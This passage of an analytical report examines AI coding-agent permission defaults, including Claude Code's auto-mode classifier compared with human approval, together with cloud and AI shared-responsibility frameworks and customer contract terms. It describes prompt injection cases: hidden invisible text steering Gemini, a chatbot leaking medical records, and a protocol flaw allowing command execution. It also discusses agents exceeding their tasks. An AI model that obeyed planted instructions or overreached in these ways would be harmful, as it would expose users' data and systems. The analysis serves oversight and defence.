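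Asking for approval less often can therefore make the remaining approvals more useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe. Because the reviewer is simulated, this shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in practice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of programmers, hypothesizes that people review each request less closely as the number in a session grows. It suggests letting low-risk actions proceed without approval, requiring approval for risky ones, forbidding some altogether, and providing a way to undo mistakes that are missed.

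Human approval did much better in an experiment with fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants approved or denied each action, some relied on an automatic review, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Human approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than the standing rules did, and automatic review blocked 14.5 points more than the rules. People did at least as well as automatic review, although the gap of about six points could easily be chance.

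The two studies are compatible. Yan's participants answered 18 requests about everyday matters such as spending money or sending a message, while many of Anthropic's testers answered dozens about computer commands. Human approval seems to work tolerably when the requests are few and easy to understand, but badly when they are numerous and hard to understand.

### How far the comparison reaches

Anthropic's testers were working in a practice environment, not on their own systems, so they lost nothing by approving a destructive command. The insurer's programmer could lose a table of claims and perhaps her job, so she would probably read commands more carefully. But she could do much better than the testers and still fall short of the classifier, which catches 89% of dangerous commands, more than six times the testers' rate.

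The result is much weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the study measured an average person clicking through routine requests. Anthropic claims only that auto mode is better than the way most users handle those requests now. An engineer who reads every command before it runs on a live database might stop 95% of the dangerous ones. If she switched to auto mode, the share that got through would rise from 5% to 11%.

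The August study also doesn't cover sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit which files and networks an agent can reach. A sandbox prevents some harm even when nobody recognises a command as dangerous, because the command can't reach anything important. Anthropic's March article described sandboxes as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs its own configuration. A company that already runs Claude Code in a good sandbox can't learn from the study whether it could safely stop using the sandbox.

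A catch rate also needs a false alarm rate beside it, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The August article gives no false alarm rate for the study. The 0.4% rate from March is reassuring, but it came from an earlier version and from Anthropic employees, whose work may not resemble the insurer's.

Unclear instructions also cause errors. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that auto mode might allow a risky action when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an independent test of the checks in Claude Code and two rival products, found that such checks work better when the scope of the user's authorisation is explicit.

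An agent that doesn't stop for approval also does more work, so it has more chances to do damage, and a lower miss rate could still mean more accidents. In the study, 910 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past the classifier. On those figures, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before more got through than under manual approval.

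None of these figures applies directly to other kinds of human review. A claims handler who checks a refused claim reads one person's file and decides a question she is trained to answer, which differs from approving a hundred commands. The study gives the insurer no reason to drop the review that Anthropic's usage policy requires for refused claims, but it does give the insurer good reason to measure how many errors that review catches.

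### What happened in real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

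This is more realistic than the tester study but harder to interpret, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Auto mode's advantage disappears if its sessions are about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates needed to tell which mode has less of this harm.

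Users also chose their own mode. Those working on risky systems may have kept manual approval because they were worried, and their work would cause more serious accidents in either mode. The sample includes only accounts that let Anthropic use their data, which could easily leave out the most cautious businesses.

The productivity claim has the same problem. Anthropic reports that adopters of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Programmers who already used Claude Code heavily had the most to gain from auto mode and probably adopted it sooner, so some of the 25% likely comes from differences between users rather than from auto mode itself. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the pull requests were worth merging.

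Anthropic says that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested, but two of its four main tests didn't include manual review. In one of those two, the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

In the other test, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all of the protection evidently came from the models, so the test is weak evidence for auto mode and provides no evidence about human reviewers.

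Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this research, and it benefits when customers stop interrupting the agent. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. On plans that bill by use, longer work means more revenue. There are still reasons to believe the results. Anthropic published the unflattering 17% figure in March, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small design choices to explain. But Anthropic also chose the comparison group, and the classifier would have looked less impressive against careful reviewers. An outside group could repeat the study with experienced engineers working on their own code.

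### Where enterprise customers now stand

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude through the API or a cloud platform, still had to turn it on. Anthropic said the delay gave administrators time to review the change, and that it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month.

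Since September 28, interactive Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless someone has set a different mode, according to the tool's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Scripted runs, in which no one is present to answer a request, start in manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that would need approval unless the customer has arranged for it in advance.

Anthropic has moved more slowly in its other products. In late October it began making automatic approval the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. For one of these products, an agent for office work called Claude Cowork, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* confirms that new Enterprise tasks still start with manual approval, except in the side panel of the Chrome browser.

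| Where a new session or task starts | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with a person present | Automatic since August 14 | Automatic since September 28 |
| Claude Code, scripted run | Manual | Manual |
| Claude Cowork, outside Chrome | Automatic approval rolling out since late October | Manual |
| Claude Cowork, Chrome side panel | Automatic | Automatic |

So an insurer on the Enterprise plan that has never changed the settings probably has programmers in auto mode and office staff who still approve actions. A programmer with an older version of Claude Code may still start in manual mode.

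Administrators can choose a different starting mode for the whole organisation or remove auto mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code sessions start in manual mode instead at organisations that have applied its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, though staff can switch modes.

The staged rollout is mildly reassuring. A developer that cared only about revenue would have had good reason to start with its largest customers, and Anthropic instead gave them six more weeks. The delay also suggests that the company didn't think a study of average users settled the question for organisations with live systems and their own rules. But the extra time helped only administrators who used it. The default changed for the rest anyway, and the changelog entry contains no new evidence about large organisations.

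### Whether the new default conflicts with customer safety

If the testers' results are roughly right, the new default doesn't meet the conditions for a conflict for routine commands, because human approval is no longer worth its cost. Suppose that one command in a thousand is dangerous and would cost the insurer $5,000, and that a programmer spends ten seconds, worth 25 cents, reading each request. If human approval were the only control, it would prevent 0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000 = $0.68 of expected harm per request, so it would be worth having. With the classifier already in place, it would prevent only about 3 cents of expected harm per request.

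The old default was therefore better than nothing, but many customers had already stopped using it. By August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks switched off. Auto mode adds a control for those users.

On live systems, however, human review can be worth its cost. Suppose a bad change to the claims system would cost $500,000, one change in a thousand is bad, and the classifier misses 11% of the bad ones. If an engineer's ten-minute review of each change costs $15 and catches half of the bad changes the classifier misses, it prevents 0.001 × 0.11 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $27.50 of expected harm per change. That is more than the review costs, so a developer that told the insurer to drop it would be giving conflicted advice.

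Anthropic's August announcement recommends that customers review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. The documentation likewise says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. But the announcement's recommendation is easy to miss, because it comes in the last paragraph of a long article about how much better the classifier is than people. The default reaches every programmer, including those who never see the advice because they don't read to the end or follow a link to the documentation.

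The customers that Anthropic features in its publicity follow the advice. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. The insurer could rely less on individual judgment by requiring a person to approve particular commands, which Claude Code allows even in auto mode.

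Anthropic had less justification for weakening its advice on isolation than for changing its advice on manual approval. At the launch in March, Anthropic called approving every step "a safe default" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed the isolation that auto mode needs as "None" and said that a sandbox or container provides an extra layer of defence. The August study supports the change on manual approval, but none of the published tests compared auto mode inside and outside a sandbox.

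Whether this is a conflict depends on how much work a sandbox would create for the customer and how much harm it would prevent. A programmer working on a personal website may reasonably skip it. The insurer's programmers have access to medical records and payment systems, so limiting what a harmful command can reach if the check misses it is probably worth a few days of configuration. Anthropic could restore the March recommendation for such customers without bringing back permission requests.

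## The shared responsibility model, from cloud computing to AI

When Anthropic stopped listing isolation as a requirement for auto mode, it left the insurer to decide whether its own programmers needed a sandbox. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage, have long used a shared responsibility model that assigns each security task to the provider or the customer. Microsoft and an industry coalition have since adapted this approach to AI. It works well when each party can see and fix what it is responsible for, which is less often true of an AI model than of a rented server.

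### How Amazon divides the work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one physical machine into many rented ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever the customer puts there.

The division of responsibility between AWS and its customer depends on the type of service, as AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* explains. If the insurer rents a bare virtual server, it must install the operating system's security updates, set up the firewall and look after its own software. If it rents only storage for its claim files, AWS runs the operating system, and the insurer mainly decides who may open the files and whether to encrypt them.

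Both AWS and the customer are responsible for some tasks. AWS patches its infrastructure while the customer patches the operating system it installed, and each trains its own staff. AWS calls these controls shared, but each party has a separate job and can tell when that job is done.

This is a sensible way to divide most of the work. AWS can't know which of the insurer's employees should see medical records, and the insurer can't post guards at a data centre. But AWS also chooses a new server's default settings, and the distinction between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud doesn't settle who is at fault when a customer keeps a weak default.

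### The Capital One breach

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One disclosed that a hacker had stolen personal information about some 100 million Americans from servers the bank rented from AWS. The hacker got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured, then used permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended.

The dispute was about server-side request forgery, a technique in which an outsider gets a server to make requests for them. The tricked server may hand over its own login credentials, which an AWS feature called the metadata service supplies to software running on the server. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Amazon "knew, or should have known" of the weakness and shared responsibility for the theft. They asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and attached an email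 that they said showed Amazon already knew of such attacks. According to CIO Dive, the senators also pointed out in their letter that Google's and Microsoft's clouds had mandatory protections against the technique and AWS did not.

AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the bank's firewall and permissions, and told Wyden that request forgery was not the primary factor. He added that AWS gave customers documentation, guides and professional help. Duo's *AWS promises to scan for misconfigured servers* notes that many of AWS's security tools were not on by default, so an administrator had to read that guidance to use them. Schmidt's best argument, reported by Banking Dive, was that only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control". A setting that exposes one company's private records may be what another company needs for a public website.

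Wyden had given a good answer to this in an earlier letter to Amazon, covered in Compliance Alliance's *More US Lawmakers Questioning Capital One, Amazon*. He argued that if many customers make similar mistakes with the same product, it is reasonable to ask whether its maker should make it safer. One misconfigured firewall is weak evidence of a problem with AWS, but the same error at fifty companies would suggest that AWS makes that error too easy to make.

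The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2020) fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving major systems to the cloud, and for correcting the problems too slowly. The regulator supervises national banks, so its decision doesn't settle how much blame Amazon deserved. But it does show that deployers who buy from a large provider still have to assess the risks themselves.

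AWS promised to scan for suspicious configurations and warn customers, and in November 2019 it launched a second version of the metadata service with extra protection, but customers had to choose it. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), the company made the safer version standard in its own Linux system in March 2023 and for servers launched through its quick-start page in November 2023, and planned to do the same for newly released server types from mid-2024. AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2* warns that servers from before then may still run the old version.

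The safer version was optional for most new servers for about four years. AWS maintains that both versions are "fully secure", and it probably moved slowly because customers' existing software relied on the old one. That is a good reason not to change running servers, but a weaker reason to give the old version to a customer with no existing software.

### Microsoft's three layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed a shared responsibility model for generative AI in July 2023, and Microsoft had its own by September 2024. Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs, the application layer connects the model to data and other software, and the usage layer covers what people do with the result. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

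As in the cloud model, the division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. An insurer that subscribes to a finished assistant leaves Microsoft responsible for most of the platform and application, while one that builds a claims agent on Microsoft's cloud takes on responsibility for the application. Microsoft applies the same division to "AI risks" in general, not only to security.

Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as its Copilot assistant, and to build custom systems only when those don't meet their needs. This helps Microsoft sell its products, but it's also good advice for a company without security engineers, because the company has to protect every part it builds. For riskier work, Microsoft recommends requiring human approval before an AI system takes actions such as sending data outside the company. It has also added a separate responsibility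 model for agents.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

A much more detailed scheme appeared in May 2026, when the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). Most large American developers belong to the coalition. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI among the founders, and OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) announced Meta's membership in February 2026.

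Employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta reviewed the framework, so developers had a say in defining their own responsibilities. The credits list no insurer, hospital or consumer group as an employer, though many contributors give no employer.

CoSAI uses five layers where Microsoft uses three, mainly because it treats customer data and model training as separate subjects.

| Layer | What it covers | In the insurer's case |
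|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Internal rules, legal compliance, staff training | The insurer decides which claims the agent may handle |
| Information | Classifying data and limiting its use | The insurer marks medical records as sensitive |
| Application | The agent's design, guardrails and connections | The software firm that built the claims product, or the insurer if it built its own |
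| Platform | Hosting, access tools, running the model | The cloud company |
| Model provider | Training, testing, publishing known weaknesses | The developer |

CoSAI then describes four operating models, which are ways of buying AI. The customer's share of the work grows from one to the next.

| What the customer buys | Examples | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A finished application | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot | Set business rules, classify data, train staff |
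| A platform with ready-made models | AWS Bedrock, Google Vertex AI | Also choose and evaluate a model, and design the application and its safety systems |
| A platform for building agents | CrewAI, LangChain | Also define the agent's limits, tools and rules for human override |
| Bare computing power | A model the customer runs on rented servers | Nearly everything above the hardware, including the model's safety |

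The central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, "to prevent overlaps", even if several parties work on it. For example, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems, although the deploying organisation does some of the work.

CoSAI doesn't follow this rule consistently. Its grid of layers and operating models marks the customer's role as "Shared" in 11 of 20 places. This is defensible, because a layer contains many components and each could still have one owner. It's harder to defend marking accountability for the text an AI system retrieves from documents as "Shared" too, as CoSAI does when the customer builds on a managed platform. If the insurer's agent retrieves repair invoices this way, that text includes the fraudster's white text, so one of the insurer's most serious risks has no single owner.

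The rule also fails for the most autonomous agents. CoSAI sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from search tools to systems that make decisions across a whole business. The user's organisation is accountable for what the agent does at the lowest levels, and the application developer is accountable at the middle levels. At the top two levels, where people handle only exceptions or review the results afterwards, the agent platform's supplier and the application developer have "shared accountability". A claims agent that settles routine claims by itself would belong in these top two levels.

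CoSAI's other requirements for these agents are demanding. Every autonomous agent must allow immediate human intervention. At the top two levels, organisations must test the off switch every month or after each deployment, keep full logs of the agent's actions and regularly review its permissions. An insurer that did all this would have much better evidence about its agent than one that followed only a usage policy.

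### A chatbot that reveals personal data

CoSAI illustrates the framework with a prompt injection that gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Suppose the insurer runs such a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, and an attacker uses it to obtain other people's medical details.

| Party | What it answers for | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
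| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses | Had the developer published how often such attacks succeed? |
| Platform provider | Keeping each customer's systems separate | Did the leak stay within the insurer's own data? |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and data access controls | Why could the chatbot reach other people's records? |
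| Deploying organisation | Classifying data, defining what the chatbot may access, and incident response | Who approved the connection, and who could switch it off? |

The access controls probably matter most. If the database returned only the logged-in claimant's file, a successful injection would reveal nothing about anyone else. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for these controls but has the insurer define which data the chatbot may access. If the insurer asked for a connection to the whole database and the software firm built it without objecting, each could fairly blame the other.

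CoSAI's framework also leaves liability and compensation to the law and to contracts, and advises organisations to make their contracts cover both. If someone's medical records leaked, she could learn from the framework which company should repair the access controls, but not which company owes her compensation.

An even larger gap comes from the coalition's scope. CoSAI covers security and excludes safety, bias detection and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Its scope therefore includes the leak of medical records but probably not a wrongful refusal caused by a misread date, although the refusal may harm the claimant more. The coalition's own examples go beyond this scope and include Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a passenger without any attack.

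### Where the comparison with cloud computing breaks down

A leak like this usually needs several weaknesses at once, so there may be no single answer to which layer failed. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts on the chatbot. The model obeys 2% of them, the guardrails miss 10% of those, and the access controls are too loose in 50% of the rest. That leaves 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 leaks. Halving any one of these rates would have prevented five leaks, so each party can truthfully say that another could have prevented half of them.

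Responsibility for a failure can be hard to divide in cloud computing too. In the Capital One breach, the bank was responsible for its firewall and permissions and Amazon for the metadata service, and people still disagree about how much each contributed. But an engineer can read a firewall rule and check whether it was wrong, whereas nobody can point to a line in a language model that made it follow a planted instruction.

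The insurer also can't inspect or repair the model. A cloud customer can patch a known flaw in its operating system, but if the insurer finds that its model obeys a certain kind of planted text, it can only report the problem, add controls around the model or switch to another one. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes AI developers for often leaving security to users who can't fully assess the risks. It adds that the complexity of agents has outgrown the expertise of typical software developers as well.

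A developer can change the model after the insurer has tested it. The 1,500 error-free reviews that would justify no longer checking refusals cost $15,000 at $10 each, and they are much weaker evidence about the next version of the model. Repeating them for four new versions a year would cost $60,000. CoSAI makes the developer responsible for publishing information about each version and the customer responsible for evaluating the model. A developer could considerably reduce the cost of repeated reviews by keeping old versions available for longer.

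Holding a single party accountable also works poorly for harms that two parties can each prevent, as Shavell's work on joint precautions implies. Suppose leaks cause $400,000 of expected harm a year. The developer could halve this by spending $50,000 on training the model to resist attacks, and the insurer could halve it by spending $50,000 on access controls.

| Who takes precautions | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
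|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Only the insurer | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Both | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

If only the insurer were responsible for leaks, the developer would have no financial reason to act, apart from its reputation, and the total cost would be $50,000 higher than necessary.

CoSAI can reasonably reply that it assigns each component of the system to a different owner instead of making one party accountable for the whole leak. The model developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility and the application developer for the access controls, so both should take precautions.

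That defence depends on knowing what counts as doing the job properly. No developer can promise that its model will resist every planted instruction, and CoSAI does not specify an acceptable failure rate. The duty to document weaknesses is much clearer, but a developer could meet it by publishing a warning and leaving its customers to deal with the danger. The warning would still help customers who can act on it, but the developer would have less reason to improve the model.

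### Whether clear ownership ends the blame

CoSAI (2026) argues that when ownership is unclear, nobody fixes the problem after a failure. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. If each layer has an owner, the parties can ask which controls failed and who has to repair them.

This is persuasive for emergencies. If the chatbot exposes 50 files an hour, it will expose 2,400 during a two-day argument over who should act. If the insurer has already named someone who can switch it off, that person can do so without knowing who was at fault, and the chatbot might expose only a few dozen.

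The argument is weaker for what happens afterwards. AWS had published its division of responsibility to customers, but that didn't prevent the dispute over Capital One. The senators understood the division but disagreed with it. A framework that its members' customers and claimants had no part in negotiating could easily provoke the same objection.

### Weaknesses that vendors called expected

Two disputes over AI products have followed a similar course. In 2025 the security company FireTail reported that Google's assistant, Gemini, would follow instructions written in invisible text. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), an attacker could hide such text in an email or a calendar invitation and wait for the user to ask for a summary. Google declined to treat this as a security bug, telling FireTail that the attack "can only result in social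 engineering", which means tricking a person rather than breaking into a system.

Google's reason has some merit, since a user can still decide not to act on a misleading summary. But people usually resist social engineering by noticing something suspicious, and here the suspicious part is invisible to them. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that DeepSeek and Grok had the same weakness, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it. As with Amazon's metadata service, competitors had already found a way to protect their users. This matters to the insurer because invisible text in an email works much like white text on an invoice.

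The other dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for connecting AI systems to data and software. The insurer's agent might use it to reach the claims database. Researchers at OX Security found that a design choice in the protocol could let attackers run commands on some of the computers that use it. They estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, according to Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim*. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), they had raised the issue several times since November 2025, and Anthropic declined to change the design.

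Anthropic described the behaviour as "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this is the company's only word on the record. The fuller explanation comes from OX, which says Anthropic's position is that the design is a secure default and that developers who use it must check their own inputs. Microsoft and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also told the researchers that the behaviour was by design. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026), the vendors argue for flexibility. They say a universal standard should not limit what developers can run, so the people who build applications must check what goes into them, and users must decide which projects to trust.

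A standard that blocked every risky command would also block useful ones. But TechTalks objects that a flexible standard leaves a difficult security task to tens of thousands of developers, many of whom are not security engineers. Even if owners secured 95% of the 200,000 installations, 10,000 would remain exposed. OX argues that a single change to the protocol could have reduced the risk for everyone downstream. Who is right should depend largely on how much existing software this change would have broken, which isn't clear. OX and FireTail sell security services and benefit from publicity about serious flaws, though this doesn't make their findings wrong.

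CoSAI's framework, which the coalition approved about five weeks after the protocol dispute reached the press, supports both sides. It gives companies that provide agent frameworks the "primary responsibility" for safety controls when an agent uses its tools, which favours the researchers if Anthropic counts as such a company. It also makes application developers responsible for checking inputs, as the vendors said.

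Some weaknesses are different from ordinary bugs. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be clearly undesirable, give attackers meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. A model's general tendency to obey planted text would probably not meet the last condition, because no complete fix exists. The Gemini weakness probably does meet it, since three competing products resisted the attack.

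Token revenue doesn't explain either refusal well. Filtering out invisible text would hardly reduce customers' use of Gemini, and the insurer's agent would have just as much to do under a safer protocol. The vendors more likely wanted to avoid the cost of the repair, complaints from developers whose software stopped working, or responsibility for similar future reports. If the protection costs as little as Google's competitors make it appear, leaving it out of Gemini probably still meets the test for a conflict with customer safety.

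### Secure by design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants software makers to do much more of this work. In April 2023, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on "secure by design" software. They asked makers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes and to deliver products with the important protections already turned on, at no extra charge.

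Software companies often publish hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safer after buying it. CISA and its partners proposed "loosening guides" instead. The product would arrive in its safest practical state, and the guide would explain which protections a customer could relax and the risks of doing so. A customer who never read the guide would keep those protections, whereas Capital One had to read AWS's guidance to find many of the protections available to it.

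CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre extended the approach to AI in November 2023. In their guidelines, they ask providers to make the most secure option the default, and to tell customers about any risks they can't remove and how to use the product safely despite them. CoSAI's members have accepted the principle, at least in general terms, because OASIS Open lists promoting secure-by-design practices among the coalition's aims. European law is less specific about defaults. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the AI Act's most demanding duties against misuse fall on providers of the largest models. The cybersecurity duty is to protect the model and its infrastructure from threats such as theft, which is similar to AWS's responsibility for security "of" the cloud.

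With a secure default, the insurer's agent would arrive unable to pay anyone new without approval. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers like the insurer, and 80% of them keep whatever setting they receive. Then 200 customers would use approvals if they were off by default, and 800 would if they were on. In the earlier example, each customer gained $250,000 a year from approvals, so the safer default would be worth $150 million a year to the additional 600 customers. The developer would lose $100,000 in margin on each of them, or $60 million in total, so a voluntary principle may not be enough.

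Schmidt's argument about customers' intentions applies here too. A developer doesn't know which garages the insurer trusts, and no default could suit every customer. But a default only has to be reasonable for customers who haven't made a choice. The insurer can add its usual garages to an approved list in an afternoon, while trying to recover $10 million from a fraudster could take years and still fail.

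A harder problem is that customers switch off protections that annoy them, as many Claude Code users did with approval requests. CISA and its partners partly anticipated this and advised makers to consider how much each security setting burdens the user. On this view, an automatic check that people leave on can be a more secure default than an approval request they dismiss without reading, provided the maker has measured both.

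Defaults can also protect people who never see the settings. A claims product could send every refusal to a qualified person for review unless the insurer deliberately changed that setting, although no setting will stop a model from misreading a handwritten date. Anthropic's usage policy already requires this review for most refusals, so the default would mainly build an existing rule into the software.

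## What the customer contract says about losses

CoSAI's framework can identify who should repair a failed control, but the contract largely determines who pays for the damage. In the earlier model, a developer has more reason to recommend a control when it bears a larger share of the harm, λ. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms both keep that share small.

### What Anthropic promises

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer is responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them.

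Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs will be accurate, complete or free of errors. If the model misreads the date on a claim form, for example, Anthropic hasn't broken a promise. Its definition of the services includes documentation, so its technical advice comes without a guarantee too.

This is a reasonable position for a product known to make mistakes, but it leaves the customer with few ways to hold Anthropic responsible. The customer would have to show that Anthropic was negligent or broke a duty it accepts, such as keeping the customer's data confidential. Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses that follow a suspension. If it reasonably but wrongly suspects the insurer of breaking the usage policy and cuts off the claims agent, the insurer pays for the disruption.

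### A $4 million loss

Suppose a company pays Anthropic $300,000 a year in equal monthly amounts, and its agent makes an error that corrupts thousands of orders. Repairs cost $1 million, and the company loses $3 million in profits while it can't ship anything.

Anthropic's terms prevent either party from recovering lost profits, revenue or data, or other indirect losses. They cap recovery for any other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

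| Step | Most the company could recover |
|---|---|
| Whole loss | $4,000,000 |
| After excluding lost profits | $1,000,000 |
| After capping the rest at 12 months' fees | $300,000 |
| If the company had been a customer for only two months | $50,000 |

The company can therefore recover at most 7.5% of its loss, and only if it can establish a claim. If its chance of doing so is one in five, the claim is worth $60,000, or 1.5% of the loss, before legal costs. The company might also recover less than the cap if most of the repair bill went on recreating deleted records, because Anthropic could argue that this was a loss of data.

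The cap depends on fees already paid, so it is lowest just after launch, when the customer knows least about how its agent behaves. It also falls when a cautious customer uses the model less. If the insurer in the earlier example added payment approvals, its spending would fall from $1 million to $800,000, and its cap would eventually fall by $200,000 too.

These limits cover negligence and product liability as well as breach of contract, even if the loss was foreseeable. There is no exception for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. However, the limits apply only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs the contract for customers outside Europe, generally doesn't let a company escape liability for its own fraud. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company warned investors that it could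 face large claims over harm by agents and that its contract protections were uncertain.

Under the terms, a single arbitrator decides such a dispute, in San Francisco for American customers. A customer can't take it to a jury or join a class action. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers are unlikely to learn from the result.

### When someone outside the contract sues

The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to pay certain third-party claims. Anthropic gives its customers only one, for claims that their paid use of the services or the outputs violated someone's intellectual property. If a publisher sued the insurer because Claude had copied the publisher's text into a letter, Anthropic would defend the case and pay any judgment. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent the claim arises from the insurer's own data or from combining Claude with other companies'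 technology.

Anthropic gives no indemnity for a wrongful refusal or a leak of medical records. If a claimant sues the insurer over either, the insurer pays and can try to recover some of the money from Anthropic within the ordinary limits.

The customer's promise to Anthropic is broader. It must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to any use that breaks the usage policy, and pay the judgment. Suppose the insurer dismissed its reviewers and a court ordered Anthropic to pay $5 million to claimants whose refusals nobody had checked. The insurer would owe Anthropic the full $5 million, but for a loss of its own it could recover at most $1 million from Anthropic, the amount of its annual fees.

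The customer must also indemnify Anthropic for claims related to its inputs or other data it provides. A claim form is an input, so Anthropic could argue that this covers a lawsuit over a misread date even if the insurer had followed every rule. The clause more naturally covers complaints about the data itself, such as a breach of privacy. The broader reading would cover nearly every lawsuit about the agent, and the separate clause on usage policy breaches would be almost redundant.

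There is a good argument for making customers pay when they break the policy. Anthropic can't see whether the insurer has reviewers, but the risk of an uncapped bill gives the insurer a reason to keep them, and those reviewers also protect claimants. Making the customer pay is harder to defend when Anthropic's own advice contributed to the breach.

### If the customer followed lighter advice

Suppose the insurer follows advice, from an Anthropic engineer or a guide, that it can stop reviewing refusals once the agent has proved reliable. It stops after three months, and claimants later sue Anthropic successfully. Stopping the reviews broke the usage policy, so the insurer must indemnify Anthropic unless one of the contract's exclusions applies.

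Anthropic loses its right to be indemnified to the extent that the claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract. Careless advice isn't on that list. The insurer could argue that an engineer who knew the rule and recommended breaking it committed wilful misconduct, or that the advice was misleading enough to be illegal. If either argument succeeds, the words "to the extent" might let the arbitrator divide the costs. But the insurer would need proof of what the engineer knew and said, so a written record of the advice could make a large difference to what each side pays.

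The guide itself would be little help, because Anthropic's contract doesn't name guides among its documents and overrides any outside understanding. Two less conspicuous clauses make the insurer's position worse:

- Anthropic doesn't give up a right by failing to use it. If its engineer watched the insurer work without reviewers for six months and said nothing, Anthropic could still enforce the rule.
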